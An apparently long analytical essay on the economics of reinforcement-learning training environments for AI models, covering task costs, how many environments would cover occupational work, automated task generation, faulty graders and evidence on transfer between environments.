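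For the second example, Dwarkesh Patel describes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that building a separate training process for this laboratory's macrophages, and then another for its next small chore, would not be worth the cost.

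Suppose three biologists each spend five hours a week on this for 48 weeks a year. At $50 an hour, their time costs $36,000 a year. If training a model requires 500 tasks at $1,000 each, including computing power, the training costs $500,000, or almost 14 years of the biologists' labour. After paying for inference and checking at the same rates as before, the laboratory would save at most $21,600 a year. If it changed its staining method or microscope after two years, it would have recovered at most $43,200, less than 9% of the training cost.

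If twelve laboratories with similar slides could use the same training, they would together save just over $500,000 in two years, enough to cover its cost. A single laboratory could break even in the same time if each task cost about $86 instead of $1,000.

The example also assumes that the model needs 500 new tasks for this chore. A cheaper image classifier trained on labelled slides might be good enough, as the AI researcher suggested. A model that had practised on many other laboratories' slides might need only a few labelled examples in its instructions, as a new employee would. Patel argues that workers are valuable because they pick up such chores without anyone building a training process for them. The story is therefore a strong objection to the coverage argument but a much weaker one to the generalization argument.

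Patel accepts that it makes sense to train a model once on common tools, such as web browsers, rather than separately for every customer. He disagrees with people who expect rapid automation about how much of a job consists of such common skills. He thinks a typical worker does a hundred things a day that require judgement or knowledge of their workplace, and that these things change from day to day. If he is right, *N* is close to one for much of the economy.

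### What a comparison with wages leaves out

People who favour buying environments often point to how much the world spends on labour. Mechanize estimates pay in the United States at around $18 trillion a year, and Patel puts the wages of the world's knowledge workers at tens of trillions. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments is less than 0.01% of Mechanize's estimate.

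The wage bill shows how much a successful system could be worth, but not how likely anyone is to build one. In the large-occupation example, the tasks cost $440 million and success would save $12 billion over two years, so a buyer who cared only about the average result would break even if the chance of success were just under 4%. A laboratory could sensibly buy the tasks even if it thought they would probably fail, so its willingness to pay is poor evidence that they will work.

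Patel uses the same wage figures to argue that current models fall short. He writes that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI that could do what knowledge workers do, and that in December 2025 the laboratories' revenue was far below that. He rejects the explanation that companies are slow to adopt new technology. Companies hire people all the time, he argues, and a model as capable as a person should be easier to bring in than a new employee. This argument is reasonable for models that could replace a whole employee, but less convincing for models that can do only part of a job, since an employer may have to reorganise the work before saving any wages.

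The company that pays for the training may also receive little of the benefit. If a laboratory collected 5% of the $6 billion saved each year in the large-occupation example, it would earn $300 million a year and recover its $440 million in about a year and a half, ignoring its other costs. But competitors may be able to buy the same training material. Suppliers can offer standard data sets to several customers, according to EconoTimes, citing Forbes. Two laboratories with equally good models would then compete on price, and most of the saving would go to the employers who use the models. Patel expects this competition to stay fierce because the leading laboratories keep overtaking one another.

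Such competition would make automation cheaper for employers, and it wouldn't stop automation as long as at least one laboratory could cover its costs. It could still discourage laboratories from paying for environments that competitors can also buy. Exclusive rights offer some protection, but they cost four to five times the usual price, which would raise the price of a $2,000 task to between $8,000 and $10,000. This increase would hardly matter for an occupation with two million workers, but it would make an environment for a small group of specialists even harder to justify.

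## How many environments would cover the work people do?

Mechanize's founders based their guess of 10,000 years' worth of tasks on how much practice would use up a frontier laboratory's computing budget, so the number does not depend on how many kinds of work people do. A laboratory could buy 10,000 years of programming tasks and cover no other occupation. If models need practice at each kind of work, estimating how many environments they need means counting the kinds of work, which is much harder.

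### How much practice would use up a frontier budget?

Barnett and colleagues scaled up from DeepSeek-R1. At five minutes each, its supposed 600,000 problems add up to 5.7 years of task-time (the time a person would need to do the tasks) around the clock, or 25 years of 2,000 working hours. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and that a run as expensive as frontier pre-training would use about 6 × 10²⁶. A run with a thousand times more computing power would then need a thousand times more task-time, or about 6,000 years around the clock. They rounded this to 10,000 and said only that it was probably the right order of magnitude.

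The calculation assumes that future runs make as many attempts at each task, and as many passes through the collection, as DeepSeek-R1's did. With four times as many attempts per task, a quarter as many tasks would use up the budget. It also assumes that an hour of task-time always takes the same amount of computing power, although larger models need more per token.

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives different starting figures. It lists only 26,000 mathematics questions for reinforcement learning, along with smaller sets on code, science and logic. The 600,000 figure counts worked solutions produced by a partly trained model, which the team then used for training by imitation. For R1-Zero, a version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the paper reports 10,400 steps of 32 questions each and 1.6 passes through the collection, which implies about 208,000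 questions. At five minutes each, that is two years of task-time instead of 5.7, and a thousandfold increase gives only 2,000 years.

However, the computing figure also looks too high, and correcting it pushes the estimate back up. R1-Zero made 16 attempts per question. Erdil and colleagues attributed 64 to DeepSeek-R1 when they estimated training costs; with 16, their $2,400 per task would be $600. Even if every attempt had run to the maximum length, a standard rule of thumb gives roughly 6 × 10²² operations, a tenth of the figure that Barnett and colleagues used. Reaching 6 × 10²⁶ would then take about 20,000 years of task-time, and more if most attempts were shorter. If a frontier model needs ten times as much computing power per token, the estimate falls to 2,000 years. So 10,000 years is a reasonable middle guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

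Ten thousand years of practice around the clock is 87.6 million hours, or almost 44,000 working years. Barnett and colleagues compare this total to the effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the video game GTA V, at around 10,000 years each. Those are working years, because programmers work ordinary hours, so the practice would amount to more than four such projects.

If the average task would take a person eight hours, 87.6 million hours is about 11 million tasks. At typical prices of $200 to $2,000 each, they would cost between $2.2 billion and $21.9 billion. The table shows how the total cost changes when tasks are longer or more expensive.

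| Length of each task | Number of tasks | Price of each | Price per hour of task-time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87.6 million | $200 | $200 | $17.5 billion |
| 8 hours | 11 million | $200 | $25 | $2.2 billion |
| 8 hours | 11 million | $2,000 | $250 | $21.9 billion |
| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $2,000 | $50 | $4.4 billion |
| 40 hours | 2.2 million | $20,000 | $500 | $43.8 billion |
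| 160 hours | 550,000 | $20,000 | $125 | $11 billion |

The total cost depends only on the price per hour of task-time. Using longer tasks saves money if their price rises more slowly than their length, but it also means fewer separate tasks, and so probably less variety.

Existing collections are much smaller than 11 million tasks. Reflection used nearly a million, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training on over 100,000 coding tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. If each copy supported 500 tasks, 11 million tasks would need 22,000 copies. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt calculates that $1 billion would buy a million tasks at $1,000 each, or 10 million at $100, and expects builders to make many similar tasks in one batch, which lowers the price. But Erdil and colleagues point out that cheap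 tasks tend to cover "a narrower slice of the task distribution", so ten million of them may be less varied than one million expensive ones.

### How many kinds of work are there?

The usual inventory of American work is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database. It describes each occupation in short task statements, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants. The *Task Statements* file in O*NET's August 2026 release lists 18,838 of these statements. They cover 923 occupations, according to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*.

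Many of these tasks could never go into a software environment. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to judge 17,951 statements from an earlier release and found that 43.9% required a physical body. The models scored the remaining 10,000 or so on eight features, including how reliably a grader could check the result and how cheaply a builder could simulate the setting. Data entry, proofreading and payroll ranked as the most suitable occupations. The two weakest features overall were checking the result and the variety of situations one task can involve.

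Other researchers have defined this work more narrowly. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, kept statements about work that involves using a computer. *GraphForge* (2026), a paper on a method for generating training tasks, combined similar statements into general task types. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) kept only regular tasks in occupations that mainly use computers.

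| Source | What it keeps | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Tasks that need no physical body | about 10,000 |
| Wang and colleagues | Tasks that involve a computer | 5,806 |
| *GraphForge* | Digital work, as pairs of an occupation and a task type | 3,419 |
| *Future of Work with AI Agents* | Computer tasks that workers do more than once a month | 2,131 |

If each of 10,000 O*NET statements needed 500 practice tasks, covering the whole list would take 5 million tasks and cost $1 billion to $10 billion. A large laboratory could afford that, but O*NET is a poor guide to how many different things a model would have to learn.

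O*NET makes some work look more varied than it is, because it ties each statement to a single occupation, even when people in other occupations do nearly the same thing. The 3,419 pairs in *GraphForge* contain 891 task types. If practice in one occupation carried over perfectly to the same type of task in another, a laboratory would need about a quarter as many environments.

A much bigger problem is that one statement can cover a huge number of local variants. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink give the example of "Draft written correspondence", which is routine for a legal secretary but can be a high-stakes strategic task for a chief executive. O*NET separates those two occupations, but it does not separate secretaries at two law firms with different templates, software and rules about who has to approve a letter. If each of the 10,000 statements had 100 variants different enough to need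 their own practice, there would be a million kinds of task.

O*NET also leaves out rare work by design. Since release 29.0, it has kept a task statement only if at least 25% of surveyed workers consider it relevant to their job, so a chore that exists in one laboratory, such as the biologists' macrophage sorting, would never appear. The list also becomes outdated. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) warns that some occupations' tasks may have changed or become obsolete, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports new task ratings for 205 occupations in the August release, less than a quarter of the total.

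Even a perfect list of tasks would not show how much time each one takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates this for nearly 18,000 task statements by multiplying how often workers do a task by how long it takes each time. The frequencies come from O*NET's surveys. For the durations, a language model judged which of two tasks takes longer, and the researchers calculated durations that fitted these rankings and added up to a normal working day. The durations therefore depend on the model's judgement, although the researchers also collected data from workers in several occupations to check them. By one common measure, language models could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take up only about 16% of the therapist's time. Coverage, the share of working time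 that a set of environments prepares a model for, can therefore be much lower than the share of tasks those environments cover.

### How much of this work do existing tasks cover?

Nobody outside the laboratories can map the environments that laboratories have bought onto occupations, but researchers have mapped public benchmarks, the collections of tasks that developers use to test models. Wang and colleagues had a language model match tasks from 43 benchmarks to O*NET's categories. The tasks matched 56.5% of the occupation categories and 85.4% of the skills. Those percentages correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities, which suggests that a single matching task could be enough for a whole family to count as covered.

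Most of the tasks were in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the tasks and legal work for 0.3%, although the researchers classified 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital. They think developers favour work that is easy to specify and check. Barber and Denain found strong growth in environments for office work, so laboratories' private purchases may be better balanced, but most of those purchases are secret.

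Such mappings can also overstate what benchmarks cover. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to 24 of O*NET's 41 work activities, and the other 17 were physical or managerial. It lists MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, among the benchmarks for "Assisting and Caring for Others."

Some builders now use O*NET to decide which training tasks to create. *WorkGenesis* (2026) draws on 65 occupations. *GraphForge* deliberately spreads its tasks across 246, but according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026), its final collection contains training examples from only 2,153 tasks, which is fewer than one task for each of its 3,419 pairs of occupation and task type. Builders can therefore target a wide range of work, but a model trained on one attempt at drafting one kind of letter is far from prepared for that part of a job.

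### Most tasks or a whole job?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the economy contains a million kinds of task, and that the time people spend on each is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The second most common kind takes half as much time as the most common, the third takes a third as much, and so on. The share of working time covered by the *k* most common kinds is then:

coverage = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000)

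The top 1,000 kinds cover about 52% of working time, the top 10,000 about 68% and the top 100,000 about 84%. Each tenfold increase adds only 16 percentage points.

Now suppose a job consists of 20 kinds of task, each drawn independently with probability proportional to its share of time. A model that can do the 100,000 most common kinds can do about 17 of the 20 in an average job, but the chance that it can do all 20 is 0.84²⁰, or about 3%. To fully cover half of all such jobs, the model would have to do about 610,000 of the million kinds.

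The table adds a cost for each level of coverage. It assumes that every kind of task needs 500 practice tasks at $1,000 each, including computing power, as in the macrophage example. The last column assumes that one environment, at the same price, prepares a model for 100 kinds of task with no overlap.

| Kinds covered | Share of working time | Chance that a 20-kind job is fully covered | Cost without transfer | Cost at 100 kinds per environment |
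|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.0002% | $0.5 billion | $5 million |
| 10,000 | 68% | 0.04% | $5 billion | $50 million |
| 100,000 | 84% | 3% | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 610,000 | 97% | 50% | $305 billion | $3 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | $500 billion | $5 billion |

If skills learned on one task did not transfer to others, a laboratory could cover half of all working time for about the price of a few hundred thousand ordinary tasks, but replacing whole employees would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If software does 17 of a job's 20 parts, the employer still needs someone for the other three, although one person might do those parts of several former colleagues' jobs. Rare events cause a similar problem for self-driving cars.

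Tasks within a real job are more alike than the 20 random draws, so a model that can do most of an accountant's tasks can probably do the rest. If the tasks in each job were either all covered or all uncovered, 84% coverage of working time would mean that 84% of jobs were fully covered. For any given coverage of working time, the true share of fully covered jobs should be somewhere between the figures for this case and for random draws.

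How quickly working time falls with rank matters even more, and nobody has measured it. The top 1,000 kinds would cover about 98% of working time if time fell with rank to the power of 1.5, but only about 3% if it fell with the square root of rank. Data on how people use Claude give some support to a pattern like 1/rank. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), the least common 80% of task categories made up 12.7% of conversations, which is close to the 11% of working time that the bottom 80% of kinds take up in the illustration. But the Claude data show where people find a model useful, which may be far more concentrated than work itself.

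High scores on a few parts of a job can hide this problem. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), AI models scored 0.88 on 114 items related to the work of economists, but those items covered only 2 of the 10 relevant work activities. People also have to connect the parts of a job, for example by taking a figure from an email, checking it in a database and updating a customer's record. *Work Agents* reports that a model passed 12.83% of a set of automation tasks after training on environments with a single service, and 33.33% after training on the same number of examples from environments that combined several services. Practising each kind of task separately would probably leave a model unprepared for much of the work that connects them.

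### What transfer does to the count

If training on one kind of task transfers to 100 kinds, every cost in the table falls by a factor of 100, more than any plausible change in the price of a task would cut it. If practice in a few hundred varied offices taught a model to learn any office's rules from its documents, the million local variants would add little to the cost.

But assuming no overlap is optimistic. If each environment prepared a model for 100 randomly chosen kinds of task, some kinds would benefit from several environments and others from none. Then 10,000 environments would cover 63% of the kinds instead of all of them. Fully covering half of the jobs that involve 20 kinds of task would take about 34,000 environments instead of 6,100, and cost $17 billion instead of $3 billion. Overlap may be hard to avoid, because good training seems to require some of it. One researcher told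 Barber and Denain that the skills in a set of tasks should be similar and build on common ones.

Training may also fail to transfer to the rare tasks a model must handle to do a whole job. An environment for processing invoices might help with invoices at thousands of companies but not with one company's unusual way of handling disputes. In that case, coverage of working time would rise quickly while few jobs became fully automatable. A laboratory also can't assume that the first few environments will bring a proportionate share of the benefit. In *Agent World Model* (2026), training on 10 environments made a model much worse on outside tests, while training on 100 and then 526 improved it.

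## Can AI systems build the environments themselves?

AI systems can already turn code repositories into training tasks for a few cents each, although many of the resulting graders are probably faulty. Office work is harder to convert because it rarely comes with tests that a builder can reuse. If models learn to build good environments for most kinds of work, laboratories could afford millions of tasks but would have much less reason to buy environments.

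### Why is it hard to build more by hand?

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the bottleneck is managing them and controlling quality as output grows. Another said the company's earnings were limited only by how many tasks it could make at the required quality. A researcher at a younger AI company similarly found it hard to recruit people to oversee the work and to be sure that contractors weren't just having a language model do it. AI can make the problem worse, because a builder can now generate a plausible environment much faster than anyone can check it. The buggy website copies that a laboratory researcher complained about are an example.

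An undated Mechanize guide for job applicants describes the work in more detail. One engineer took each task from the first idea to a finished grader, usually in about a week. Engineers wrote little code themselves and instead prompted coding agents to build features, write tests and analyse other agents' attempts at the task. Having an idea and making a first grader was usually the easy part. Most of the effort went into correcting the grader over many rounds, each of which could be slow because frontier models took a long time to attempt the task.

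The guide gives two examples of unfair graders. One checked for a particular parameter name that the model had no way of knowing. The other graded a task that told the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, so the grader found no changes and gave it zero.

An engineer who finishes one task a week makes about 48 a year. At that rate, the 11 million tasks in the earlier estimate of a frontier training budget would take about 230,000 engineer-years. Coding agents were already doing most of the writing at Mechanize, so a large increase in output would require automating the checking as well, which the company was working on.

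### How does a pipeline generate a task?

Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, generated tasks by planting bugs in working programs:

1. They chose 128 popular Python repositories.
2. A coding agent installed each program and ran its tests. A person then spent about eight minutes per repository checking the installation and making the test results readable by machine.
3. A model or a simple script created the starting state by planting a bug, for example by rewriting a function, deleting a condition or undoing an old improvement.
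4. The pipeline ran the program's existing tests and kept the bug only if at least one test that used to pass now failed. The program's tests then served as the grader.
5. A model read the bug, a failing test and the error output, and wrote a bug report to serve as the instruction.
6. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted a sample of the tasks, some of them several times, and succeeded in 36% of attempts. The researchers kept the successes as example data and limited how often any one task appeared, because tasks that the model solved repeatedly made the training worse.

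Every task made this way has a solution, because removing the bug restores the program.

Building an office environment takes more invention. *Agent World Model* generates a database with sample records, then the tools for reading and changing it, and finally the grading code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a more elaborate process. A planning agent designs a workspace, other agents fill it with files and records, and a reviewing agent checks that names, dates and totals agree. Another agent explores the workspace and writes tasks, each with a list of yes-or-no criteria. Code checks exact facts, such as a value in a database, and a judging model checks the rest. Models of different abilities then attempt the tasks. A reviewing agent reads the attempts, loosens criteria that reject good work and tightens those that accept incomplete work.

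### How many tasks survive, and how many are faulty?

Two projects started from pull requests, which are changes that programmers proposed to a project, instead of from planted bugs. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) used changes that came with tests. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) could also use changes without tests, because it had separate agents install the program, write new tests and write the instruction.

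| Project | Candidates | Tasks kept | Share kept | Model cost per task kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | about 100,000 planted bugs | 50,137 | 50% | 3–5 cents |
| Badertdinov and colleagues | 583,809 pull requests | 32,079 | 5.5% | 6 cents, for installation only |
| Zhao and colleagues | 6 million pull requests | 100,000 | 1.7% | – |

Yang and colleagues spent $1,360 on models and used about 20 hours of one researcher's time. The model spending came to 2.7 cents per task, but it covered bug reports for only about 10,000 of the tasks. Writing the rest would raise the average to about 5 cents, still 4,000 times cheaper than a $200 task. Badertdinov and colleagues lost most of their candidates because their agent had only one try at installing each program and succeeded for about 20% of repositories. In a separate test, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the success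 rate from 27% to 63%, so a developer willing to spend a little more could get many more tasks from the same candidates.

These low prices do not include a thorough check of the graders. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did such a check on SWE-Gym, an older collection of 2,438 tasks based on pull requests. Collections like this usually accept a task if the original programmer's fix passes the tests and the unfixed program fails them. This shows that a model can pass the tests, but not that every correct fix will pass. Zhang and colleagues had two AI models look for requirements in the tests that a correct fix might not meet. For each suspicious requirement, coding agents wrote a different but reasonable fix and ran the tests on it. The tests rejected such a fix in 55% of the 2,001 tasks judged. Counting only the tasks that both models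 finally considered faulty, the figure is 48%.

The opposite error, accepting a bad solution, was also common. After removing or repairing the faulty tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,854 different solutions that passed the tests and found that at least 26% of them broke something else in the program.

People had written most of these tests to protect their own code, not to grade code written by others. Zhao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by writing each instruction after the tests, so that it could mention any names the tests required. Four doctoral students examined 100 of the resulting tasks and judged 94 valid. This is encouraging, but reviewers can easily miss an unfair test. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI found unfair tests in most of the problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of test problems, even though people had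 already screened it.

The usual filter discards tasks that a model never solves, but it leaves in the most harmful errors. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those the model never solved had an unfair test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved, so a zero pass rate more often indicates a bad grader than a hard task. But a model learns almost nothing from tasks it never solves, so discarding them mainly saves computing power. The faulty tasks it sometimes solves remain, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model learned anything.

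One of these tasks was to warn users that a feature would be withdrawn, but the tests required the original programmer's exact wording. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two passed because they happened to match the wording, and four failed only because they didn't, so training rewarded the model for guessing the wording. Training on audited tasks instead of the originals raised the model's scores on two outside tests by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Replacing only the tasks that were never solved produced no such gain on average.

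### A few expensive tasks or many cheap ones?

In August 2025, Erdil and colleagues argued that cheap tasks waste computing power. They also predicted that within about a year laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models and rely less on large numbers of low-paid contractors. Their argument about quality is sound, but it assumes that quality requires expensive labour. Suppose a generated task costs 5 cents, a thorough automatic audit costs $100, and the audit rejects 55% of tasks. Each surviving task then costs about $222, close to the bottom of the usual price range for purchased tasks. The $100 is a guess, and the true cost may be lower. Zhang and colleagues found that a single model's assessment, made without running any alternative fixes, agreed with their full audit on 91% of tasks for one model and 95% for the other.

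An audit can remove unfair tasks, but it can't make an easy or repetitive task useful. Mechanize wanted each task to expose a real weakness in frontier models, preferably with several sources of difficulty. One example is a subtle display bug that a model could solve only by questioning a simulated colleague. Planted bugs are usually simpler. Of the bugs that Yang and colleagues had a model write, the cheapest were also the least useful for training a small model. After training on them, the small model solved 5.7% of test problems. It solved 9.2% after training on bugs made by undoing past code improvements, but those bugs cost about 15 times as much to generate.

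A large stock of tasks is not always useful either. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) had 2.2 million tasks available in 147 environments, but its training run used only 30,509 of them. Another million similar tasks would have added little to that run, though better ones might have helped.

Other people expect models to take over most of the building. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's copy of Greenblatt's post asked why the post gave so little weight to this possibility, which could make AI progress self-reinforcing. The reader also asked how confident Greenblatt was that models were many years from building hard environments on their own, such as the software that lets GPT play Pokémon. A year later, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that the model was beginning to construct its own training tasks, though this ability was "far from perfect". DeepSeek trains the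 model to improve by rewarding it for tasks that are both correct and difficult.

If AI systems can build environments themselves, supply would no longer be a serious limit. This would make it more plausible that environments can automate jobs, but there would be less reason to buy them. Suppliers could still sell things that are hard to generate, such as records of real work and experts' judgements about what counts as good work.

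### Can a model grade work that it cannot do?

Having models build their own training environments risks circularity. A model that can't distinguish a sound legal argument from a merely plausible one will probably write a grader that rewards plausible arguments, and training with that grader would reinforce the original weakness.

One reply is that setting a problem can be much easier than solving it. Yang and colleagues' bugs cost a few cents each to plant, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to fix them 64% of the time with a budget of up to $2 per attempt. The builder has an advantage because it starts with the answer, a working program. The security tasks in *MiMo-V2.6* rely on the same advantage. A model has to find an input that crashes a program through a known flaw, while the grader only has to compare the type and location of the crash with an existing report.

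Checking is also easier when a correct solution is available. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) gave agents programming problems along with one correct solution to each. OpenAI's Codex examined 20,375 submissions and found 589 that the official tests had wrongly accepted. Models can also practise writing graders. *ExecCritic* (2026) trains a model to write tests by rewarding it for tests that accept correct fixes and reject incorrect ones.

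But all these methods need a trusted answer, and models are less reliable without one. Badertdinov and colleagues compared AI judges' labels with human labels of vague instructions in an existing collection. With the prompt they chose for their pipeline, a judge caught only about 10% of the vague instructions, although 83% of those it flagged were vague. Their pipeline used three judges and dropped an instruction if any judge flagged it, which should catch more, and newer models may do better.

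For much office work, a trusted answer exists only if an expert provides it. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes a compromise for the semiconductor industry, in which experts review realistic work scenarios and a pipeline turns them into environments and tasks. This reduces the expert time needed per task, but experts can vouch only for the scenarios they have seen, and the model still has to fill in the rest. Circularity is therefore a much more serious worry for law or management than for programming.

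### What do developers buy, build and generate?

Developers of open-weight models, whose trained weights are published, report building many environments automatically. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes tens of thousands of coding environments built from GitHub and 1,827 generated environments for general tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports over 10,000 coding and terminal tasks from automatic pipelines, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* lists 50,000 general tasks in generated environments. Developers also adapt existing environments and tasks. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes planting new bugs in existing environments, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes rewriting verified tasks and making them harder.

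People still contribute some of the material. DeepSeek takes difficult coding sessions from its employees and outside partners, and Xiaomi's employees submit real programming requests. *MiMo-V2.6* also mentions tasks from licensed data vendors, and the GLM-5 team wrote some science questions with annotation companies. Zarov and colleagues built most of their environments in-house and took the rest from public collections. Nearly all the public environments had problems, such as incomplete instructions or missing solutions, and took a lot of work to repair.

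These reports do not show how developers divide their spending. A million generated tasks at 5 cents each cost $50,000, as much as 25 purchased tasks at $2,000 each. A developer could therefore generate almost all its tasks and still spend most of its task budget on suppliers. The reports are also not evidence of what the leading American laboratories do, since those laboratories can afford more expert labour. But one founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing", which takes business from suppliers whether people or models build the environments.

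## Does training in many environments carry over to new ones?

Training a model in many environments usually improves its performance in similar new ones. The benefit shrinks as the new environments become less similar, and sometimes the training makes performance worse. Most published experiments used small models and fairly simple tasks, and none of those described below trained a model on some occupations and tested it on others.

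A test can be new to a model in three degrees:

- New tasks in a known environment: a model that has practised buying shoes in a simulated shop has to buy a lamp there.
- New environments of a known kind: the model has to use a different shop, or a hotel booking site, with menus and tools it has never seen.
- New occupations: the model has to handle insurance claims.

The coverage argument assumes that somebody will build environments for every common kind of work, so it requires training to carry over only to new tasks in known environments. The generalization argument also requires training to carry over to new occupations.

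### What would a fair test look like?

Tests of generalization should use environments that differ from the training environments in kind, not just in details. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) note that much of the evidence for generalization comes from switching between similar environments, such as Amazon and eBay, rather than between different domains, such as shopping and mathematics.

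Researchers also have to hold computing power fixed while they vary the number of environments, or a model might improve only because it trained for longer. In their position paper on scalable environments, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse: collecting more attempts, writing more tasks and adding environments with different rules. An experiment has to vary the last of these to test the case for buying more environments.

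Finally, the trained model has to beat the original model, before any extra training. *CrossEnv* (2026) compared training on tasks that each stay within one environment with training on tasks that span several. One of its tests was τ²-bench, in which a model serves simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Training across environments led to a better score there than training within single ones, but the score only matched the original model's. Both versions had first learned by imitation, which lowered the score, and training across environments only made up for that drop.

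Many projects first train a small model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, which can also make the reinforcement learning that follows look more effective than it is. *EnvScaler* (2026) reports that imitation alone raised scores on a test of calling software functions by 8.67 points on average, and that reinforcement learning then raised them further. *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) reports strong results from simulated environments but leaves reinforcement learning to future work. It shows that environments can produce useful training examples, but doesn't test whether learning by trial and error in them carries over to new ones.

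### What does a model learn from a single environment?

Transfer to new tasks in an environment used in training is well established. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trained small Qwen models in five environments and tested them in the same five. In SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, the score rose from 1.5 to 50.5. Gains on realistic websites and search tasks were smaller.

Practice on easy tasks can also prepare a model for hard ones in the same environment. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the easier half of the tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Its score on the harder half rose from 17.4% to 77.5%. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that practice in a simpler version of a text adventure improved performance in a more complex version by 48%, as much as practice in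 the complex version itself.

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. Xi and colleagues trained the model separately in each of five environments and then tested it in all five, with these results:

| Training environment | Score there before | Score there after | Average change in the other four, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 28.6% | 86.5% | +4.8 |
| SearchQA (questions answered with a search engine) | 31.2% | 46.1% | +5.9 |
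| TextCraft (crafting items in a game) | 33.6% | 80.9% | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 26.6% | 92.0% | +3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 67.0% | 88.8% | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41.5 points in the environment it was trained in and 3.4 points in each of the others, about a twelfth as much. A smaller model with 3 billion parameters gained 50.7 and 3.3 points.

Results for individual pairs of environments varied widely around these averages. Training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score from 28.6% to 47.1%. The original model tended to paste the whole instruction into the shop's search box, whereas the trained one searched for the key details. Training on BabyAI cut the WebShop score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list, which WebShop does not provide.

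Transfer was also uneven in other experiments. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six social settings, two of which involved haggling over prices. Training in one haggling setting raised the score in the other from 0.174 to 0.491, the largest transfer between any two settings. *Gym-V* (2026), which used visual puzzles and games, found little transfer between most of its longer games. Sometimes a model learned a default strategy that worked in one game but was wrong in another.

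Liu and colleagues saw a more worrying pattern in early experiments, where scores in the training environment rose as training went on but scores in unseen environments fell. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B in each of four environments separately to find out which kinds of environment lowered scores elsewhere the least. Training transferred better from environments that gave the model a lot of information to sort through and required long plans. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared the model better for the science laboratory environment than training on the more realistic household chores did.

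Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues also tested part of their explanation directly. They added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, without changing the tasks, and its performance in other environments improved. This result counts against ranking realism above everything else. A cheap puzzle with irrelevant details added might improve a model's general ability more than a faithful copy of Slack would, even if the copy is the best way to teach the model to use Slack.

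Other results are more favorable to the coverage argument. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5% to 86.3%. A model trained in all five environments one after another did about as well as one trained on a mixture of them. If this holds at a larger scale, a laboratory can keep adding environments without the model losing much of what it has already learned, even if the model learns only one kind of work from each.

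### Do more environments help?

*RLVE*, by Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), has the cleanest experiment on the number of environments. They wrote 400 environments by hand, each a program that can generate endless problems of one type, such as sorting a list, solving a Sudoku or finding a route through a network. The problems get harder as the model improves. They set aside 50 environments for testing and trained on collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 of the others, using the same setup each time. They repeated this with four models, three with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

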